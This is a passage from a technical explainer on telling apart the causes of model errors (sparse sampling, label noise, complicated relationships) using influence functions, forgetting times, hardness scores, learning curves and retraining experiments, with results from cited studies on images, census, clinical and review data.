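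High leverage is normal in large models. In an unregularized linear model, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average approaches 1 as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions are comparatively inaccurate for large models and proposes a corrected version.

### Grouping errors that have the same source

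*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses influence to find error slices. Its method, InfEmbed, groups test examples that the same training examples influenced, with the aim that the errors in a slice are "wrong for the same reason". Domino instead groups errors by what the images show and how the model classified them.

A list of every training example's influence would be far too long to compare across thousands of test examples. InfEmbed therefore approximates the inverse Hessian as Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has only 100 columns and λ is diagonal, and gives each example an embedding of 100 numbers:

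$$\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^\top \nabla_\theta L(z;\theta), \qquad I(z',z) \approx \mu(z')^\top \mu(z)$$

It then applies K-means, a standard method for grouping points around K centres. To explain a cluster, it sums the embeddings of the cluster's test examples and finds the training examples whose embeddings have the most negative product with that sum. Wang and colleagues call these training examples the slice's opponents and treat them as the root cause of its errors.

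On the benchmark of 1,235 models with planted faults, InfEmbed found the planted slices better than Domino in eight of nine comparisons. For photographs, the share of the ten top-ranked examples that belonged to the planted slice was 65% with InfEmbed and 40% with Domino for rare slices, 55% and 45% for correlation slices, and 67% and 60% for noisy-label slices. The exception was noisy labels in EEGs, where the share was 81% with InfEmbed and 90% with Domino. The benchmark did not test whether people could tell from the opponents which of the three faults had been planted.

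A test on X-rays came closer to that. The model sorted patients into five age groups, and Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of one group. The test images had no such marks, and the model did badly on that group. About 80% of the opponents were marked training images. But every training image of the group was marked, so someone who saw only the list of opponents could equally suspect that the group's labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users must work out for themselves which feature of the opponents caused the errors.

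### What the list looks like under each cause

Lists of harmful examples are most useful when training labels are plainly wrong. In the earlier example, the cats labelled as dogs should be near the top of the list, and anyone can see that their labels are wrong.

When the training set has few examples of a particular kind, the list can only contain the other examples that the model learned from instead. The model of house prices has learned about farmhouses mostly from other houses, so those houses will be listed as harmful, even though their recorded prices are correct. In one of Wang and colleagues' slices, an image classifier mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, and the strongest opponents were pictures of horned vipers. Removing them might improve accuracy on sidewinders, but only by making the model worse at recognising horned vipers. The list does not show whether the model needed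 more pictures of sidewinders or could not tell the two snakes apart.

A complicated relationship produces a list that looks like label noise. For a straight-line model with half the squared error as its loss, the estimated effect of removing training example i on the test loss is

$$r \, a_i \, \hat e_i$$

where r is the test example's residual. The most harmful examples are therefore those that have a large weight and lie on the other side of the line. Take a test input in the middle of region B or region C, where each of the 100 training examples has a weight of 0.01. If the test reading is 2 above the line and a training reading is 2 below it, the effect is 2 × 0.01 × (−2) = −0.04, compared with a loss of 2. In region B, the training reading is low by chance. In region C, it is low mainly because it comes from a trough of the wave. The formula gives the same score to both, and removing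 either example would reduce the loss by only 2%.

| Cause | Most harmful training examples | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse sampling | Correctly labelled examples of other, more common kinds | These examples are faulty and should be removed |
| Wrong training labels | Similar examples with visibly wrong labels | None, if someone can check the labels |
| Scatter in the readings | Similar examples that happened to fall on the other side of the prediction | These readings are mistakes |
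| Complicated relationship | Correctly labelled examples that the model cannot distinguish from the test example | The labels contradict each other, so some must be wrong |

The same problem arises in classifiers. If only the last layer's parameters count and the Hessian is left out, the influence of one example on another is

$$(y-p)^\top (y'-p')\; x^\top x'$$

where x holds an example's last-layer features, y is its label and p is the model's predicted probabilities. A wrongly labelled example and a correctly labelled exception get the same score if they have the same features, probabilities and recorded label.

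Sometimes the fault lies in the test labels rather than the training data. In a data set of news stories, InfEmbed found a slice of 139 test examples with 3% accuracy. Most, such as an earnings report from Intel, were labeled "science/technology", but the model predicted "business". Wang and colleagues suggest that these labels may be wrong. If so, listing the training examples behind the predictions would show where the model learned a reasonable answer.

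### Accuracy of influence estimates

The standard formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss rises in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, because developers rarely train them to convergence and their loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions.

Trajectory-based methods avoid the assumption by following an example's effect through the rest of training. If the model used example z′ at step s, the estimated effect on the test loss of leaving it out of that step is

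$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(z;\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z';\theta_s)$$

Here T is the number of training steps, I is the identity matrix, and ηₜ and Hₜ are the learning rate (the size of the updates) and the Hessian at step t. The gradient on the right gives the initial change in the parameters, and every later step shrinks or stretches it. With a single parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a Hessian of 2, each step multiplies the change by 0.8, so about 11% of it is left after ten steps.

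Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with the results of actually retraining without the example in that step. They found that the largest correctable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while most developers now use AdamW, which keeps a running memory of past gradients and scales each parameter's update separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true influence, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

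| Model | SGD version, highest learning rate | AdamW version, highest learning rate | SGD version, lowest learning rate | AdamW version, lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, a small language model | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

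The AdamW version is clearly better, but its errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example is used. At the highest learning rates, three of the four rankings are too poor to support decisions about individual examples. The estimated effect is also narrower than a developer needs, because it is the effect of removing an example from one training step rather than from all of training.

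Even an accurate estimate of one example's effect can miss a fault that many examples share. If ten copies of a photograph have the same wrong label, removing one leaves nine, so each copy appears almost harmless. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that such redundancy, along with distracting documents, makes attribution less accurate in language models. It also notes that earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether gradient-based methods are better than searching for documents that share words with the output.

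Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples that most influence a language model's output contain the property the model learned from them. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction ("The boy hurt himself") or a fact (Warsaw is the capital of Poland), and trained one model with all the training sentences that contained it and another without them, to check that the model learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked the sentences highly. On average the influential examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and how they were relevant varied with the property, the method and the size of the model. An influential example is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for the cause of an error, but a developer can't assume that anything odd about the example caused it.

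### When a network learns and forgets an example

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes self-influence, a training example's influence on the model's prediction for that same example, as one way to find wrong labels. If similar examples have the same label, the model would predict that label even without training on the example, so self-influence is low. High self-influence means the model gets the label only from the example itself, so the label may be wrong.

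Correctly labelled examples can also have high self-influence if they are rare. In a linear model, an example's self-influence is its squared residual times its leverage. A mislabelled example with a residual of 3 and a leverage of 0.01 has a self-influence of 0.09, and so does a correctly labelled but unusual example with a residual of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.36. George and colleagues expect detection of mislabelled examples to fail where examples are few and their labels are mixed, unless a developer can make further assumptions. Such a region could be a boundary between two classes or a place where both classes are equally likely.

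Most measures of example hardness (how difficult an example is for a model to learn) have this problem. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, wanted to separate examples that are hard because they are mislabelled, rare or complex. They count an example as complex if it belongs to a group that needs a more complex model or more data to learn. Their method has two stages:

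1. Split the training data at random into halves A and B. Train a network on A until it classifies every example there correctly. An example's learning time is the epoch (pass through the data) after which the network always gets it right.
2. Continue training the same network on B alone, while still testing it on A. An example's forgetting time is the epoch after which the network never gets it right again.

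A linear model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, shows why forgetting should depend on the cause. Training on B adds a weighted sum of B's examples to the parameters. For an example i from A, the score in favour of its recorded label then changes by

$$\Delta_i = \sum_{j \in B} c_j\, y_i y_j\, x_i^\top x_j$$

where the weights cⱼ are positive. If i is a cat labelled as a dog, B contains many similar cats with the opposite label, so the sum is strongly negative and the model soon forgets the wrong label. If i is rare, B contains nothing like it, and its score only drifts. If i is complex but belongs to a large group, B contains similar examples with the same label, which keep the score high.

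Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with more parameters than examples. Such a model forgets mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones only after very long training, and complex ones not at all. The proof assumes that B has no mislabelled or rare examples and that the groups share no features.

### Three planted faults

They then planted each kind of hardness in real images.

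In an experiment on mislabelled examples, 10% of the images in each half of CIFAR-10 had a random wrong label. When trained on the first half, the network learned many of these at the same time as correctly labelled images, so learning time did not separate the two groups well. When then trained on the second half, it quickly forgot the mislabelled images from the first half but never forgot a large share of the correctly labelled ones.

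To include complex examples, they mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with the much simpler handwritten digits of MNIST and again mislabelled 10% of each. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled images, but it forgot the mislabelled images much sooner.

Maini and colleagues studied rare examples using CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. They kept 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images of the five subclasses, respectively, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits. The network learned small subclasses later, but forgetting time had very little correlation with subclass size.

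Taken together, learning and forgetting times suggest these diagnoses:

| Learned from A | Forgotten during training on B | Suggested diagnosis | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Never | Typical example | Nothing |
| Early | Quickly | Ambiguous example | Whether people agree on the label |
| Late | Quickly | Wrong label | The label |
| Late | Slowly | Rare example | How many similar examples there are |
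| Late | Never | Complex example | Whether a more flexible model or longer training helps |

The evidence for the "wrong label" row is good. On CIFAR-10, forgetting time identified mislabelled images with an AUROC of 0.94, which Maini and colleagues contrast with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures that use only the first half. But in their full results, another such measure, the network's confidence in the recorded label summed over training, scored 0.95. On CIFAR-100, the share of epochs in which the network was right scored 0.90, compared with 0.87 for forgetting time. Combining learning and forgetting times was best or joint best on all five data sets, with scores between 0.93 and 0.998.

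The method also found errors nobody had planted. In a set of film reviews, the sentences the network forgot first included "Lacks depth", which was labeled positive.

There is weaker evidence that forgetting time can distinguish rare examples from complex ones. On artificial data, the network forgot rare examples slowly and never forgot complex ones, as the theory predicts. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, forgetting time hardly varied with rarity. This may be because even the smallest subclass had about 16 images in each half, so B still contained similar examples. The theory concerns groups with only one or two examples. For groups between those sizes, a developer would do better to count similar examples.

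Fast forgetting does not always mean a wrong label either. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, the first images it forgot included planes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones. These images were correctly labelled but contradicted the link between background and class in the rest of the data. Discarding them as noise would remove the examples that could train the network to ignore the background.

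The times also depend on the training run. Forgetting times from two runs with different random starting points had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times. The learning rate on B has to be similar to that on A, since a very low one causes no forgetting and a very high one can make the network forget everything. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) studied a related measure, how quickly networks lose individual examples during ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing network). Rankings from two runs had correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. On retinal scans, the correlation was 0.30 between two different types of network, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 between two runs of the same type. How quickly an example is forgotten therefore depends partly on the network, and one run is not enough to judge an individual example.

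### Which scores work for which fault

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compared 13 hardness scores with a benchmark called H-CAT. The researchers planted eight kinds of hardness in the data and tested more than 14,000 combinations of score, kind of hardness, data set and model. Random wrong labels and completely unrelated images were easy to find. Wrong labels of the kind people make, such as a car labelled as a truck, were harder to find, as were atypical images made by shifting or enlarging pictures.

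Scores that track the model's confidence in the recorded label during training worked best overall. Prototypicality, which measures an example's distance from typical members of its class, did very well on human-like labelling mistakes. Otherwise, Seedat and colleagues recommend distance-based scores mainly when the inputs have changed rather than the labels. Every score became less reliable as the share of hard examples rose.

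H-CAT left out second-split forgetting because that method needs a second data set. Its main results come from data with one planted fault at a time, so they show how well a score separates faulty examples from ordinary ones, but not from examples with a different fault. Seedat and colleagues state that developers cannot use the scores or the benchmark to identify which type of hardness a data set has.

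Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, did plant two faults together. They used small photographs in 200 classes and made some classes hard, for example by keeping only a sixteenth as many images as in the largest classes, or by altering images so that they lay close to the boundary between classes. They also replaced up to 40% of the labels in some classes at random. A good filter should remove the wrong labels and keep the hard but correct examples:

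| Score used by the filter | Rare classes: wrong labels removed | Rare classes: hard examples kept | Near the boundary: wrong labels removed | Near the boundary: hard examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 69% | 3% | 82% | 46% |
| Accuracy over training | 88% | 0.3% | 99% | 59% |
| Margin over training | 86% | 0.1% | 99% | 51% |
| Loss over training | 52% | 12% | 97% | 70% |
| Accuracy over training and centroid distance | 46% | 61% | 68% | 77% |

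The filters in the top three rows discard about half of the data. Discarding half at random would keep about half of the rare examples, so these filters remove rare examples disproportionately. A developer who cleaned a data set with these filters would make sparse sampling worse.

Forouzesh and Thiran introduced centroid distance, which measures how far an example's features are from the average for its labelled class at the point in training when accuracy reaches 50%. By then, correctly labelled examples of a hard class tend to cluster, while mislabelled ones often remain apart. On the data with rare classes, a model trained on the examples left after filtering was 34.9% accurate with centroid distance and 23.9% accurate with the margin filter. When the hard examples were near the decision boundary, however, filtering by loss over training gave slightly better accuracy (50.7% against 49.8%).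 The best score therefore depends on why the examples are hard, which the developer is still trying to find out.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) finds a similar limit in the entropy of a network's predictions, which can't reliably separate mislabelled images from hard ones. The paper adds a measure of whether the network's prediction agrees with the label during training. The two nearly always agree for easy images, agree only some of the time for hard images, and usually disagree throughout training for mislabelled images.

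Persistent disagreement with a label is strong evidence that the label is wrong, but not proof. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection that people have since relabelled. All 66 disagreed with the original label on 1,892 images. Of those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Many of the 39% with a correct label showed several objects, so the classifiers could have named another one. The test also missed about four-fifths of all the wrong labels.

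### Weak regions these scores can miss

All of these scores grade existing training examples, so they can't flag a region that has none, and the examples elsewhere may all look sound. If a hospital has never recorded an EEG from a child, its training data contains no child's recording to flag as rare or mislabelled. Distance from the training inputs would reveal that gap, but learning and forgetting times would not. Splitting the data in half also leaves fewer examples in regions that already have few. If each example is assigned to a half independently at random, a region with two examples has a 50% chance of having none in one of the halves.

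Second-split forgetting also cannot diagnose a model that is too simple for the relationship, because it starts with a network that has learned every example in A. The network in the planted test learned the complex examples slowly, but it could learn them. A straight line in region C never fits the crests and troughs, however long it trains. Failure to fit the training data would be a useful warning, but it would not distinguish region C from region B, where the same failure would occur.

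The good results for wrong labels come mainly from random mistakes, which the rest of the data contradicts. If one annotator labelled every photograph of a certain breed of cat as a dog, half of those photographs would go into B with the same wrong label. The product yᵢyⱼ in the formula for forgetting would then be +1, so training on B would reinforce the mistake. The network would remember these photographs as firmly as correctly labelled ones, and a developer reading the table of diagnoses would class them as typical or complex.

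## Changing the data or the model to test the cause

If a second annotator relabelled some of those cat photographs, this would reveal the mistake that doesn't show in the training scores. Sceptics about explanation would go straight to such a test. In their view, an explanation gives a developer only a hypothesis, which is tested by changing the data or the model, training again and checking whether the error in the weak region changes as predicted. Nodet and George tested their uncertainty estimates this way, by correcting noisy labels or adding a missing group and then continuing training.

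### Three changes in three regions

Regions A, B and C all have an expected squared error of 1.2. A developer who doesn't know the cause can try three changes in each region.

The developer could collect ten times as much data. Suppose they take ten readings at x = 0 and ten at x = 1 in region A. The mean input stays at 0.5 and Sxx rises from 0.5 to 5, so the leverage of the test point at x = 2 falls from 5 to 1/20 + 1.5²/5 = 0.5. The expected error is then 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Regions B and C get 1,000 evenly spaced points instead of 100, which barely reduces their expected error because the variance of their predictions was already tiny.

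We can also replace every label, in both training and test data, with the average of four independent readings. This divides the noise variance by four. The error in region A falls to 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and the error in region B also falls to about 0.3. The error in region C falls only to 0.05 + 1.0 = 1.05, because the bias remains.

The developer can also make the model more flexible, for example by adding a sine and a cosine with the frequency of the wave in region C. This removes the bias there and leaves an error of about 0.2. In region B, the extra parameters fit a little more noise and raise the error from 1.20 to 1.23. In region A, two training points cannot determine four parameters, so the developer has no reason to expect an improvement.

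| Region | Cause | Original error | Ten times the data | Four readings averaged | More flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sparse sampling | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No gain expected |
| B | Label noise | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| C | Complicated relationship | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Each row has a different pattern, so the three changes together identify the cause, but no single change does. More data does not distinguish B from C, and a more flexible model does not distinguish A from B. Averaging does not distinguish A from B either, because the model in region A amplifies the noise in its two labels and so benefits from cleaner ones. A developer who tried only averaging would conclude that region A had a labelling problem.

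If these were the only possible causes, more data and one of the other changes would be enough. Trying all three also helps to detect a missing feature. In the version of region B where an unrecorded property accounts for 1.0 of the noise variance of 1.18, repeated readings of the same example share that property, so averaging four of them lowers the error only to about 1.1, as in region C. But in this version of region B, neither a more flexible model nor more data helps.

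The effect of each change also depends on how the developer makes it. Averaging only the training labels would leave the error in region B near 1.2, because the test readings would be as noisy as before. In region A, one new reading at x = 2 would reduce the error to 0.37, almost as much as the eighteen extra readings at x = 0 and x = 1. That reading would also give a first indication of whether the relationship stays straight beyond x = 1.

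All these figures are averages, but a developer sees only one result. With 100 test readings, the error score in region B has a standard error of about 0.17, so a fall from 1.2 to 0.3 would be obvious, but a change of 0.1 could be chance. In region A, the original line may happen to pass close to the true value at x = 2, and more data would then seem not to help.

### Learning curves for separate groups

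Chen and colleagues estimate whether more data would help without the expense of collecting it. They train models on subsets of the existing data, plot the error against the number of training examples, and extend the curve to larger numbers. They do this separately for each group of people that the model serves.

The expected error for a group is the sum of its noise N, bias B and variance V, so the gap between two groups is

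$$\text{gap} = \big|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\big|$$

These differences can offset each other. Suppose neither group has any bias, the first has noise of 0.15 and variance of 0.05, and the second has noise of 0.10 and variance of 0.15. Their errors are 0.20 and 0.25. Unlimited data would remove the variance and leave errors of 0.15 and 0.10. The size of the gap is 0.05 before and after, so a developer who looked only at that would think the data had no effect.

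For each group g, Chen and colleagues therefore fit a curve of the form

$$\text{error}_g(n) = a_g\,n^{-b_g} + d_g$$

where n is the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as n grows, and d is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If d is well below the current error, more data should help.

A high d does not show whether to improve the readings or the model, because it combines noise with any bias that remains with unlimited data, and neither depends on the number of examples. With n examples, the average error of the straight line is 1.18 + 2.36/n in region B and about 1.20 + 0.40/n in region C. Even perfectly measured curves would level off at almost the same height, although region B needs better readings and region C needs a better model.

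Comparing two models can separate part of the bias from the noise. The noise is the same for both models, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one model's error from the other's. In region C, the flexible model's error is 1.0 lower than the straight line's, and that difference can only come from bias and variance. Resampling gives the variance, but any bias that both models share still can't be distinguished from noise.

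The value of d is also hard to estimate. For example, the curve n^(−0.3) + 0.10 levels off at an error rate of 10%, while 0.6 n^(−0.1415) approaches zero. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the two differ by at most 0.003, which is less than the standard error of 0.009 for an error rate of 0.19 measured on 2,000 test examples. At a million examples, they would give 0.116 and 0.085.

Some learning curves do not have this shape. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined curves for many kinds of model on 265 data sets. About 14% of the curves significantly broke the usual pattern, either because the error rose at some point as the training set grew or because the returns did not steadily diminish. This happened for 3% of the curves for random forests but 28% of those for a standard neural network. A rise in error after adding data therefore does not prove that the new data are bad.

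### The gap in income predictions

Chen and colleagues applied their method to US census records of 32,561 people. A random forest predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as an input. Among people who did earn more than that, it missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men. These figures come from a single split of the data, and the difference was within the margin of error, but the learning curves averaged results over 50 random splits.

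The gap in false negatives between the sexes shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Variance therefore explains part of the gap at small sample sizes, and forcing the model to treat the sexes alike at that stage could have reduced its accuracy unnecessarily. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 0.04 in false negatives and 0.08 in false positives. The gap in false positives was already 0.08, so more data of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

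This test increased the numbers of men and women together, so it does not show whether data on women would help more than data on men. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* adds that the experiments did not measure variance directly. For each of several standard data sets, it trained 101 models on resampled versions of the data, combined their predictions and abstained where the models disagreed too much. Most gaps between groups then nearly disappeared. The income data were one of two exceptions, which suggests that variance does not fully explain the gap in those data.

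To see whether noise also contributed, Chen and colleagues estimated bounds on it with three methods:

| Method | Noise for men | Noise for women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Mahalanobis distance | At most 0.29 | At most 0.13 |

The nearest-neighbour method relies on Cover and Hart's 1967 proof that, with unlimited data, a rule that copies the label of the most similar example makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. If the rule is wrong 19% of the time, the noise should be between roughly 10% and 19%. The other two methods measure how far apart the high and low earners are in the feature space.

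The nearest-neighbour ranges for men and women do not overlap, and Chen and colleagues conclude that noise may contribute substantially to the difference in overall error. All three methods give men the higher upper bound, but the size of the difference is very uncertain because the nearest-neighbour and Bhattacharyya ranges contradict each other for both sexes. The lower nearest-neighbour bound is also unreliable with limited data, because the nearest example may not be very similar. This makes the nearest-neighbour rule less accurate and can push the lower bound, which is half the rule's error rate, above the true noise.

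These bounds also concern all errors together, and the model made more errors for men, so the bounds cannot explain why it missed a larger share of high-earning women.

### Where new variables are needed

If noise causes a gap, a developer has to decide which new variables to collect. Chen and colleagues look for clusters of people with unusually large gaps. In the income data, they split people by whether they were above or below average on one feature at a time. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men.

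They suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories could help. This is the same kind of hypothesis that error slices produce. To test it, someone would have to record those categories for a sample of managers and retrain the model.

In their study of intensive care, Chen and colleagues used the frequencies of 10,000 words in clinical notes to predict, with a logistic regression, whether each of 25,879 patients would die in hospital. They sorted the notes into 50 topics and compared error rates for five ethnic groups within each topic. For cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for patients recorded as "Other". Hispanic patients made up only about 3% of the data, so the 0.12 is based on few cases.

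They varied the size of the training set and estimated that more data would not reduce the error for cancer patients. They recommended adding features instead, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history. The flat learning curve is a good reason not to collect more notes of the same kind, but it does not establish that features are missing. The model adds up a weight for each word, which may be too simple to predict death from cancer, and that bias would also leave the curve flat. It would be easy to test this by training a more flexible model on the same notes before obtaining laboratory data.

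The clearest test of sparse sampling as a cause of error used 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. A model predicted each reviewer's rating from the text, with a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues then held the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and increased the number for books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men. Because only the data for books by women changed, the drop is good evidence that the model had too few reviews of them.

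The curves fitted to the same data show why extrapolation needs caution. They predict that the error with unlimited data would be 0.0011 for men's books and 0.0013 for women's. A model with that error would typically predict a rating to within about 0.03 stars, which is hard to believe for reviews written by thousands of different people.

### Rare groups that gain nothing from more data

A group can be rare in the training data without that rarity causing the errors. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* by fine-tuning image and text classifiers on 11 versions of each data set. Each version had the same total number of examples, but the share from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

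Accuracy on some groups depended heavily on having training data from them. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any of them. But a model for chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether its training data contained only older patients or none. Patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray training data, and raising their share did not reduce the model's loss on them. Across the data sets, neither a group's rarity nor its initial error consistently predicted whether raising its share would help.

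A better predictor was how differently the model represented two groups internally. Alloula and colleagues compared the representations of examples with the same label, using a distance between 0 and 1. They proved that if this distance is at most ε and only the classifier on top of the representations changes, then

$$|\text{change in a group's accuracy}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|$$

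With ε = 0.05 and a change of one percentage point in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can change by up to 11 points. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very small distances, but in practice the distance also correlated with the measured benefit. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by image type improved accuracy by two or three points.

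These results fit the definition of sparse sampling, which is about how many training examples are nearby. If the model represents older and younger patients similarly, X-rays of younger patients count as nearby, and the region is well covered even if older patients are rare. The experiment replaced examples from one group with examples from the other, so unchanged performance means only that a group's own examples help it no more than the other group's examples do. A larger data set might still help both groups.

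Attributing errors to rarity is even harder for models that generate images. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that such models cannot draw. They combined 758 objects with up to two of 437 attributes, such as colours and materials, and generated 25 images for each combination. A multimodal language model checked the images, and a combination counted as an error slice if fewer than 80% of its images were correct. The search found 247,430 error slices for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

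To look for causes, the researchers counted how often concepts appeared in a random sample of a million training examples. They attributed a failure to scarce data if the concept's frequency was below a chosen fraction of the average for combinations with the same number of attributes. On average, the model did worse on rarer concepts, and a substantial share of the failures on single objects met this criterion. But the model also failed on fairly frequent concepts such as "badminton" and "sensor". The researchers warn that adding data may not fully fix even the failures they attribute to scarcity, and they did not retrain the model to test this.

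The rule in *Failure Atlas* can also attribute too many failures to scarcity. Suppose nine concepts appear 10 times each in the sample and a tenth appears 910 times. The average is 100, so nine of the ten concepts fall below even a fifth of the average, whether or not the model can draw them. The share of failures that meet the rule is informative only if a smaller share of successes meets it. *Failure Atlas* is therefore best used to choose concepts for a retraining experiment.

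### What a successful change proves

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, set out what evidence different claims about training data need. They write about pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text, but most of their distinctions apply to any model:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
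| These examples contributed to the behaviour | Influence estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether such examples will be useful in later training |
| A shared property explains their contribution | Inspection of the examples, with rival explanations considered | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| The pattern predicts new cases | Predictions checked on separate evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
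| Changing the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and looks for side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| The data shaped the model's computation in a particular way | A separately tested account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

A repair can work even if the reason for trying it was wrong, as the row on changing the data shows, and this limits the sceptics' position. Averaging readings reduces the error in region A to a quarter of its original value, although the main problem there is that the training points are few and far from the test point. A developer can rule out competing explanations only by making other changes for which those explanations predict different results.

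A failed repair can be equally misleading. Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues that used influence estimates to find the training documents behind a small language model's toxic output. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

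The first test failed because whole documents were the wrong unit to remove, so it did not rule out the training text as the cause. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words or from odd words in harmless text. When the researchers instead suppressed what the model learned from selected words and their immediate neighbours, about 2% of the text, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

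### Retraining, new labels and side effects

Experiments on data can require a lot of retraining. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) fits a learning curve to each slice of a data set to decide where to collect more examples. With ten slices, ten sample sizes and five rounds of updates, varying one slice at a time takes 500 training runs. *Slice Tuner* reduces this to about 50 by shrinking all the slices together and measuring the error on each one. This makes the diagnosis less clear, since a slice's error may then rise because other slices have lost examples. The curves were also least reliable for small slices, where a developer most needs them.

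Testing for errors can be expensive even without retraining. The *Failure Atlas* search generated about 11 million images for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

New examples and labels cost money too, and the cost varies between groups. Tae and Whang paid online workers four cents for each face photograph they found. On average, finding a photograph of an Indian woman took 105 seconds, while finding a photograph of a Black man took 68. The workers sometimes sent duplicates or photographs of the wrong group, so someone had to check the results. Averaging four readings in region B requires three more readings for every training and test example there. For past events, such as the sale of a house, a second independent reading may not exist.

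A change that improves the model in one region can make it worse in another. When Tae and Whang added photographs of white men to a data set for classifying faces by race, the loss fell for white women but rose for most other groups. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that adding medical data from other sources can reduce both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group. They think the result depends on whether the benefit of a larger training set outweighs the harm from data that differ from the cases the model will face.

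In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied such side effects in 12 hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another. At one hospital, adding data from any source made a logistic regression more accurate overall and for both white and Black patients, but less accurate for patients recorded as "Other". At another, even adding data from the same hospital sometimes reduced accuracy for a minority group.

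Tan and colleagues also found that three common rules for choosing which data to add did not reliably help a group: choosing the source with the highest proportion of patients from that group, the source with the most patients from that group, or the patients most similar to those in the test data. These results qualify Chen and colleagues' 2018 advice to collect more samples where variance is high. They assumed that new data would come from the same distribution as the old, but a hospital may have already used all the data it has from that distribution.

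Accuracy was lower in groups where the proportion of positive predictions differed more from the proportion of positive outcomes. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts death for 10% of a group in which 25% die must be wrong for at least 15% of its members. Tan and colleagues found that adding data and then recalibrating the model's probabilities improved accuracy for the groups more than either step alone.

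Some of the apparent side effects may be due to chance. Each test set had 400 patients, so a group that made up 5% of a test set would have only 20 patients, and one patient would change the group's measured accuracy by five percentage points. To tell real harm from chance, a developer needs enough test examples from every group, including groups on which the model was already accurate.

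## Can label noise be told from a complicated relationship?

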